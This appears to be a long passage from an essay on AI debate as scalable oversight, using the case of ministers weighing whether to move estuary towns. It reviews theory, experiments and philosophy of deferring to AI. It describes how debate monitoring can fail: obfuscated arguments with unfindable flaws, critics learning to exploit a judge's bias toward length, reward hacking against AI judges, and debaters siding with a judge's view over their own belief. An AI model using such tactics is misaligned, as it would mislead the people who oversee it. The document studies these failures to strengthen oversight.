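This example adapts one that Irving and colleagues give about counting prime numbers. They also imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A debate can be short because it follows one line of objections and replies, and a system that abandons its argument loses.

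### Four premises

The general argument that debate favours the truth has four premises:

1. It is harder to defend a false answer than to refute one.
2. Each system can find the flaws in the other's case.
3. The judge can correctly settle the last small step.
4. Training brings both systems close to the best possible play.

If all four premises are true, the best way for a system to win should be to tell the truth. Each premise is harder to establish for questions of wisdom than for questions about doorsteps.

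Lies about the houses are hard to defend because the figures have to add up. But a system could argue coherently, without getting any sums wrong, that the ministers should give people living in 2100 a tenth of the weight they give today's residents, even if that is a terrible answer. Many wise judgements also weigh several considerations at once, whereas a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that one system could summarise all the considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they aren't sure that it works in general.

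Two equally able systems may still miss flaws in each other's arguments. If two copies of one model have learned the same mistake about silt, neither will point it out.

The judge can sometimes settle a small step without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues give an example from advanced mathematics, where someone who didn't know what the terms meant could still see that a conclusion followed from three agreed statements. They admit that readers may feel uneasy about relying on this. In the debate about the towns, the last step might be to decide whether it is worse to make a seventy-year-old leave home or to let a family live with a 1% risk of flooding each year. That question is small enough for a minister to answer, but no measurement can settle it.

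Training could also fail to reach the best possible play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and the first to lie again then wins. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that a 2025 proposal by Buhl and colleagues for showing that debate makes AI systems honest also depends on assumptions about whether training converges and explores enough. Self-play training has worked very well in Go, but few problems are two-player games, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out. For the towns, the judge's verdict would have to determine the winner, as the rules do in Go.

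### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that computers need to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. What this judge can decide depends on who is helping:

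- With no help, it can decide only the problems it can solve by itself (the class P).
- With one adviser, it can decide any problem where it can check a proposed solution, as with a Sudoku (NP).
- With two debaters who play perfectly, it can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that took (PSPACE).

PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most experts believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this. One adviser can show the judge a plan, but a debate can also test whether the plan has an answer to every objection, whether each answer survives every further objection, and so on. To count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ one by one, a computer would test about 10³⁰ numbers. In a debate, the systems would halve the range about 100 times, and the judge would test a single number.

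Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, and that this procedure defines the right answer. The assumption about computing power has turned out to be very important.

### A flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics problems. They changed the rules whenever they found a dishonest tactic that worked, such as using a vague word and deciding later what it had meant. To counter this in AI systems, they proposed *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

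But they found no rule that would stop *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. Suppose the claimant says that a sea wall will hold until 2060. It divides the wall into 1,000 sections and claims that each will hold, but one will fail. The challenger has learned from the history of old walls that this one will fail somewhere, but it would need a month of modelling to assess each section. If it picks a section to dispute without that modelling, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that will fail. Otherwise the judge's engineers find that the section is sound, and the claimant wins.

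The challenger could instead argue from the history of old walls. The claimant would reply that every section is sound, so this argument must contain a mistake, although the claimant can't say where. The judge then has two long arguments that can't both be right, and each side says the other's contains a mistake but can't locate it.

If engineers inspected 20 of the wall's 1,000 sections at random, they would have only a 2% chance of finding the weak one. For a 95% chance, they would need to inspect 950. If the wall could fail only when at least 100 sections were weak, inspecting 20 would reveal a problem about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind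 of argument.

A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build one by repeatedly choosing a claim that sounds reasonable, would support the debater's answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. After enough of these claims, several will probably be false, and neither side will know which.

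If the debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to roughly NP, with a judge who may also use random checks. Debate would then add little to what a single adviser could show by writing out a full proof.

The problem is especially serious for wisdom. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from experience or from concepts the layperson lacks. A system that was wise in Delaney's intuitive sense might be right that the towns should move and still lose the debate to a system whose argument had a thousand plausible steps.

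### Writing everything out

The first of two theoretical responses requires the claimant to write out every step of its argument. The challenger reads it all and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates of this kind in which an honest system with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. In the debate about the wall, the claimant would have to show its modelling for each of the 1,000 sections, and a fast machine could read all of it and point to the first step that was wrong or missing.

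The method can also handle steps on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would call the study clearly flawed. If the challenger objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

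The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, provided that small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. But in the paper's printed proof, the judge may need about 20 million answers to the disputed question if a small change in people's answers can change the probability of the conclusion by at most the same amount. Figures in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of this one uses different constants, so 20 million isn't an estimate of how many answers a real debate would need.

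The main limitation is that the claimant must be able to write a complete argument, with steps that people could check if they had enough time. An honest claimant that knew from experience that the wall was sound would still have to spend a thousand months on modelling. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol meant to keep debates short without letting obfuscated arguments win. One system, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the *estimator*, gives each a probability. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

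In the debate about the wall, the estimator could give each section a 99.9% chance of holding, which fits its belief that about one in 1,000 will fail. The prover doesn't know which will fail. If it says that 99.9% is too low for section 412, it will usually be right that the section holds, but the estimator already expected that. On average the prover gains nothing, so it can't win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can make such estimates without much more computing power than the prover uses.

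However, an honest prover may also lose. If all 1,000 sections are sound, its case depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which no human judge could reliably detect. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps can't change the conclusion much. Suppose there were a second bank behind the wall, so that the towns would flood only if at least 50 sections failed. Lowering every section's chance of holding from 100% to 99.9% would then raise the chance of a flood by at most 2 percentage points, so the argument would be stable.

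The protocol rejects a true claim if it has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. They also think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Stability has been hard to define correctly. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, they report that the definition in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, and that three of them found and fixed the error.

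The argument for moving the towns might be stable if ten separate considerations supported it and any six were enough. It would be unstable if the answer changed whenever the ministers gave slightly more weight to today's residents. The ministers would then probably learn only that the system hadn't proved its case, which is at least safer than believing a false argument.

### When the judge is wrong

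Debate can leave the judge with very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's work by the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, the judge has to read. Suppose one debater writes out a computation with a million steps and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the step, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

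Their proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they list real language models and human value judgements among the open problems. Bits are also a poor measure of a minister's effort, because a question with a one-bit answer, such as whether one generation should give up its homes for another, could take a month to decide.

Because the verdict depends on so few judgements, one mistake can decide it. Suppose the surveyor always gets one of the 8,192 houses wrong. If the challenger knows which one, it can lead every debate about the true total to that house and win, even though the surveyor is right about 99.99% of the houses. The claimant's best answer is then the total that the surveyor would have reached by visiting every house himself.

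That total is off by only one, but in a different kind of argument one wrong step could reverse the conclusion. With perfect play, debate finds the answer that follows from the judge's judgements, including the mistaken ones. If the judge is a minister who cares too little about people in 2100, the winning answer will reflect that.

Random mistakes are less dangerous. If the surveyor made an error on a random 5% of visits, a dishonest system would win about 5% of the debates it should have lost, and repeating the visits would lower that share. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for random variation in people's answers, but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

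According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and co-authors (2026) showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The worry also has empirical support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

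Diverse juries are harder to fool because their members make different mistakes. Suppose each juror is consistently wrong about 10% of the houses and jurors' mistakes are unrelated. With one juror, a dishonest system has about 820 houses to choose from. With a majority vote of three jurors it has about 230, and with 11 it has two or three. With 21 jurors, there is only about a 1% chance that even one such house exists. But adding jurors doesn't help with a house that every juror is wrong about. AI jurors may have this problem. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

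The ministers could look for jurors who are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as engineers trained in different countries. Choosing a jury is harder when the question is how much today's residents should sacrifice. Jurors who disagree about that may simply have different values, and a majority vote would show which values were more common on the jury. Picking more jurors from the three towns might change the verdict even if the systems made the same arguments.

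## What experiments on debate have found

Experimenters can measure whether debate helps a judge if they already know the right answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judges could not. Human judges got 60% of the questions right without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges got 48% and 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. But according to Carro and colleagues' (2026) summary of the result, when no text was hidden from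 the judges, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone.

Hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to model superior wisdom, because the judge then lacks only information. In Khan's experiment, software checked each quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the judges had instructions to trust only those. Once a debater had quoted the right sentence, the judge could understand it as well as the debater did. The ministers can already read every report on the estuary. If their adviser is wiser, it is because it weighs those reports better, and no quotation can settle how to weigh them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

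Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that seemed most likely to win. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The consultant result fits what Jones and colleagues suspect, that a lone AI persuader will lose some of its truth advantage as it becomes more persuasive. An opponent who can quote the text seems to reverse this trend. The ministers would need to know whether an opponent still helps when there is nothing to quote.

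### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. They chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the subject in general. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

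Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right at the end, and if all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Because the group started below 50%, a debate that confused people into guessing would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate made people less sure of their first opinions than that it showed them which side was right.

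In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, but the rise could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carried over, because these people ended up about as accurate as those who answered questions on the debated statement itself. But that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the results are also consistent with no carry-over. If nothing carries over, the ministers will need a separate debate for every question.

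The largest gain came from combining people's answers. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the same data as if people had voted in small groups, giving more weight to the more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. But when people discussed the debate in groups of two to four, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. If the same is true of cabinets, ministers should write down their verdicts before discussing them.

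The ministers initially put the chance that moving the towns was the better plan at 20%. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is 1.4 times as likely to favour the move if it is the better plan as if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule a verdict for the move should raise their estimate only to 25%. The same verdict from a weighted vote that is right 65.3% of the time should raise it to 32%, and one from a judge as accurate as Khan's human judges should raise it to 65%.

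Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims using sources that the researchers supplied, and the judges could question them between rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

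People with mainstream views gained the most from hearing an opponent. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, but in only 8.6% of their debates. The sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. People's confidence was also more realistic after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. But always saying 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence was only slightly more useful than that after debate, and much less useful after consultancy.

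### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Both experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half of the sessions. Earlier experiments whose results favoured debate over consultancy did the same, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). This split makes the comparison fair to debate, because one side in a debate is always wrong, but a real adviser may be right much more than half the time.

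Rahman's figures can be used to estimate how much this matters. People reached the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended the truth and in 37% of those where it defended a falsehood. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time, as they were after debates. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, whereas if they simply believed it they would be right 90% of the time.

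Debate is therefore most useful to ministers who have little idea whether their adviser is right. If the adviser's good track record already gives them reason to trust it on a question, hearing an equally skilled opponent could make their judgments less accurate. They can benefit from both the debate and the track record only if they give the record some weight when they judge the debate.

### What rhetoric can do

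*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment on how much style can change a verdict. The researchers generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices: emphasising information from the start of the debate, padding, jargon or logical fallacies. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

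On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The true figure is probably between 3 and 14 points. If a judge would side with the truth 60% of the time in a plain debate, an average shift would reduce this to about 51% if only the dishonest side used the devices and raise it to about 69% if only the honest side did. We can't tell from the experiment what would happen if both sides used them, as two copies of one model probably would.

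The researchers also selected these debates for their effect on AI judges. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six judges towards the side using the device and none away from it; otherwise, they generated another. The experiment therefore can't show how much ordinary jargon or padding affects people. It is more informative about trained debaters, because training would also favour whatever had worked on a judge.

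The estimated effects of individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but too few people saw each device for any of these effects to be statistically significant.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is much larger than the effect of the devices, but speaking order may not have caused it. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may have been easier.

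Noticing the rhetoric may help. About 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. This might only mean that better judges pay attention to physical evidence. The ministers could test this by asking a random half of their judges to list the evidence for each side before giving a verdict.

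### When a critic helps

Training an AI system takes so many verdicts that developers would want AI judges to give most of them. Carro and colleagues had AI judges read the same debates as people, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

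Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and told each judge beforehand to hold a true or a false belief about the subject. On panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The ministers therefore shouldn't expect identical AI judges to correct each other by talking.

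Elasky and colleagues studied how judges who benefit from debate differ from those who don't. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for it, another model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the proposer. This was a fairer baseline than a consultant whom researchers had told to argue for a wrong answer half the time, because the proposer always defended its own answer.

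Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models. The gain was between 7 and 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

In all three of these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might say that a program would fail on a particular input, and the judge could work through the program to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge took the criticism on trust. These judges checked answers much less often when they had a critic.

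The two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that more capable models may simply be better at both criticising and checking. The size of the gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the results by itself. In one of the pairs that benefited, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%. In another, the debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems and the judge 65.2%.

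A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The ministers might get most of the value of a debate by asking a second system for the worst mistake in the first one's advice, then having their staff check whether it is real. They could try this on old sea walls first, to see whether the critic finds errors that their staff miss and whether the staff actually check its claims.

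### Training with debate

Training against a critic might teach a system to give better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

In the ordinary version, a model wrote solutions and a weaker model judged them. The first model's reward increased with how often the judge approved its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver and critic divided a fixed reward according to the judge's votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

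With the judge alone, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the solver held its best accuracy as training continued. This matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't avoid the decline by stopping training then.

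The best accuracy was 72.6% when the model was trained on the judge's approval without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded true answers directly. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on approval and training on the truth, although the whole gap was less than five percentage points. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, so it wasn't far behind the model it was judging.

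The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. A critic that had found a subtle mistake in a thirty-year plan for the estuary might need more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

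When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Replies may therefore matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn to exploit the judge, than in the single debates that Elasky and colleagues studied.

### Arguing against one's own view

Most experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a debater that believes the wrong answer may defend it sincerely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from sincere error. They asked four language models 300 moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model kept its own answer despite the rewording, and took those answers to be the models' beliefs.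 The models then debated both sides, with another language model as the judge.

All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, almost regardless of who was debating or how. The judge was trained in much the same way as the debaters, so it may have shared many of their beliefs. If so, a debater arguing for its own belief would usually also be arguing for the judge's, and would win more often even if lying convincingly were easy.

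A separate comparison gave the opposite result. Another model, which was not told which arguments matched the debater's beliefs, rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so an argument's quality was not a sign that the debater believed it.

Models that could choose a side also often defended the judge's view instead of their own when the researchers described a judge who would disagree with them. In a debate about the towns, a system free to choose its side might pick the one it expected the ministers to like, and its choice would then not be evidence of what it believed.

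### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They measured general ability with ratings on the Elo scale, also used in chess, where a side rated 400 points higher should win about 10 contests out of 11. They took these ratings from a public ranking of chatbots, which may partly reflect what people like rather than what the models can do.

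Judges with higher ratings decided debates more accurately, while debaters with higher ratings were hardly any better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging, because the two debaters' persuasiveness can cancel out. But people won't become better judges just because AI systems improve. The researchers also gave stronger and weaker debaters the same questions, whereas the ministers would presumably ask a stronger system harder questions.

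Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen system was 400 points ahead, compared with 50% for a judge who picked sides at random. They made this estimate by extending trend lines, and allowed for a chain of judges in which each trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one. In all four oversight games they studied, including debate, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

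A much weaker judge may do better if the systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The reported gain in the judge's accuracy averages 12.9% and reaches 27.5% in some conditions. This approach would still miss any mistake the systems shared.

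### Which premises have support

The table compares the experiments. Percentages are the share of questions that judges got right, unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Judge | Task | Gap in ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Stories | Only debaters could read the text | 60% alone, 88% with debate |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | AI | Mathematics, code, logic, images | Stronger models debated before weaker ones | Better than consultancy, but not consistently better than answering alone |
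| Rahman and colleagues | People | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o with sources, ordinary people judging | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | Unfamiliar science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5, non-experts judging | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | AI | Same debates | Generally weaker models judged | Mixed |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | People | Detective stories | Not measured | Rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 points |
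| Elasky and colleagues | AI | Code and puzzles | Debater solved 9 to 50 points more problems than judge | Gains in three of five pairs |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | AI | Training on mathematics | Judge solved 67%, trained model 75% | 45% of gap to training on true answers recovered |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | AI | Questions without agreed answers | Small | Models won more often when defending their own beliefs |
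| Engels and colleagues | AI | Factual, reading and logic questions | 400 Elo points | Estimated 52% success |

Experiments on factual questions give some support to the premise that false answers are harder to defend than to refute. The support is strongest where debaters could quote a text that settled the question, and much weaker in Carro's debates on unfamiliar science. For questions without agreed answers, the evidence depends on a judge that probably shared the debaters' beliefs.

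There is less evidence that the systems can find each other's flaws. Elasky's critics were clearly better than the judge in only three of five pairs. Carro's debates were at most 600 words and Khan's at most 900, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument with a flaw somewhere in a thousand steps. Success in such short debates is weak evidence that debate would work for a long engineering case about the estuary.

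The most doubtful premise seems to be that the judge can correctly settle the last step. Rhetoric swayed human judges, length misled an AI judge, and some AI judges stopped checking once a critic was there to do it for them. Judges did best when they could check a definite claim, such as a quotation or a program's output.

Kenton's results show that training can avoid one kind of collapse when the rules are carefully balanced. They don't show that either the solver or the critic came close to the best possible play, and the need for a word limit suggests that the critic's best strategy was partly to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

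The experimenters already knew the answers to all the factual tasks, so success on them, as with sandwiching, doesn't show that debate can help a judge reach answers that nobody knows yet. Researchers could test this by holding debates on questions whose answers will become known later, such as how high next winter's surges will be, and comparing the judges' verdicts with sealed forecasts from the best hydrologists.

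## Whether deference must wait for verification

The ministers may have to decide about the towns before they have finished testing the system. They can always read its advice as one more report and make up their own minds. But many people would say that they shouldn't defer to it until they have evidence that it is wiser than they are. The argument goes like this:

1. People are justified in deferring to a system on a question only if they have good reason to think its judgement on that question is better than their own.
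2. The system's arguments can't give them that reason if it could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion.
3. A merely persuasive system could have done so, and without other evidence the ministers can't tell whether theirs is one.
4. So their reason for deferring must come from evidence other than the system's arguments, and that evidence must come first.

The opening premise still allows people to act on a warning they doubt. Suppose the system warns at midnight that the sea wall will fail before morning. The ministers think there is only a 10% chance that it is right, but they should evacuate, because a flood could kill hundreds of people and a night's evacuation would do little harm. They would be insuring against a flood, not deferring to the system, since they still think the wall will probably hold. The premise is also easy to meet when people have no idea of the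 answer, because any adviser better than a coin toss then has better judgement than they do.

The premise about arguments applies only to steps that people can't check, since a minister who accepts a step she has checked isn't deferring. The persuasion experiments suggest that when she can't check a step, being convinced of it is often weak evidence that it's correct.

Under this conclusion, ministers could rely on an institute that had tested the system instead of testing it themselves, if they had reason to trust the institute. Patients rely on a surgeon's examiners in the same way.

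"First" here refers to what justifies deference, and only sometimes to the order of events. If the ministers follow the system on Monday and see its test results on Friday, good results justify following it from Friday onwards. Monday's decision was still a gamble, even if it turned out well. A small gamble can be worth taking, since following the advice may show whether it is good. But the ministers would be wrong to hand over the large decisions in the hope that later results would justify their trust.

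### Bostrom's principle

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) seems to offer a much shorter route to deference. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In chapter 13, Bostrom argues that it would probably have more accurate beliefs than people on most topics, and that people should therefore defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". He calls this the principle of epistemic deference and applies it to values too. People may not know what they truly want or what is right, so they could let the superintelligence do some of the work of finding out.

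The principle presupposes most of what the ministers are trying to establish, because it tells people what to do once they know they are dealing with a superintelligence. It also concerns the system's beliefs, whereas the ministers see only its outputs and would need evidence that the two match. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence needn't have benevolent goals. He can set that worry aside because his chapter is about which goals developers should choose, and it assumes they could install any goal they liked. The ministers can't assume this, because they are consulting a system that has already been built.

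Philosophers of religion have found a similar difficulty. Sceptical theists hold that God may have reasons for permitting suffering that people can't grasp. Danaher compares this view with a step in Bostrom's defence of the idea that AI is dangerous. Erik Wielenberg and Stephen Law reply to the sceptical theists that God might then also have reasons people can't grasp for lying in scripture, according to an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Likewise, if the ministers excuse the system's strangest advice because its reasons are beyond them, they have to allow that it may also have reasons beyond them for misleading the cabinet.

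### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have found an authority. The most deferential answer comes from Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Zagzebski (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it, which is called *pre-emption*. People are entitled to treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

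A review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a further condition, content-independence. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. The ministers would therefore need their reason for trusting the system before they heard its answer about the towns. So although Zagzebski asks for more deference than most philosophers do, her account fits the argument for verification very well.

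Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should instead add an AI system's output to the reasons they already have and weigh them all together. Lange claims three advantages for this:

- Experts who keep using their own judgement are less likely to lose their skills.
- It gives an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when the system is outside its field or has missed something.
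- It explains why people can be right to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

The best objection is that mixing in one's own worse judgement lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, a cabinet is right 80% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors. If the ministers overrule the system on a random quarter of their disagreements, they will be right about 91% of the time, compared with 95% if they always follow it.

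Careful weighing doesn't have this effect. By Bayes' rule, the system's verdict carries odds of 19 to 1 and the cabinet's own view 4 to 1. When the two conflict, the odds are 19 to 4 in the system's favour, so the ministers should always follow the system, with 83% confidence. When the two agree, the ministers should be 99% confident. A minister who replaced her own reasons with the system's verdict would reach the same conclusions but be 95% confident in all of them. Her Brier score would be 0.048, slightly worse than the 0.043 she would get by weighing correctly.

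But if the system had already taken account of everything the cabinet knew, weighing the cabinet's view as well would count the same evidence twice, and replacement would be correct. So the choice depends on whether the ministers know something the system has missed and whether they can judge how much it matters. Lange worries that users will assume a system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons.

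*To preempt or not to preempt*, by Jennifer Lackey, concludes that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. This seems right. Replacement is especially odd when the person and the authority already agree, a case that Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). A hydrologist who has good evidence that the wall is weak shouldn't discard that evidence on learning that the system's assessment is the same.

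In practice, Lange's rule is close to replacement with exceptions. Users defer to a system with an established advantage unless the question lies outside the field where people have validated the system, there is evidence that it is biased or makes recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or users have reasons it probably hasn't considered. The estuary case meets at least the first exception, because nobody has validated the system on moving towns, and the hydrologists' dissent may be another. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference. Some systems that read medical images come close, because they do one well-defined job, have been through rigorous clinical trials, and let doctors question odd results.

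### Trust without checking

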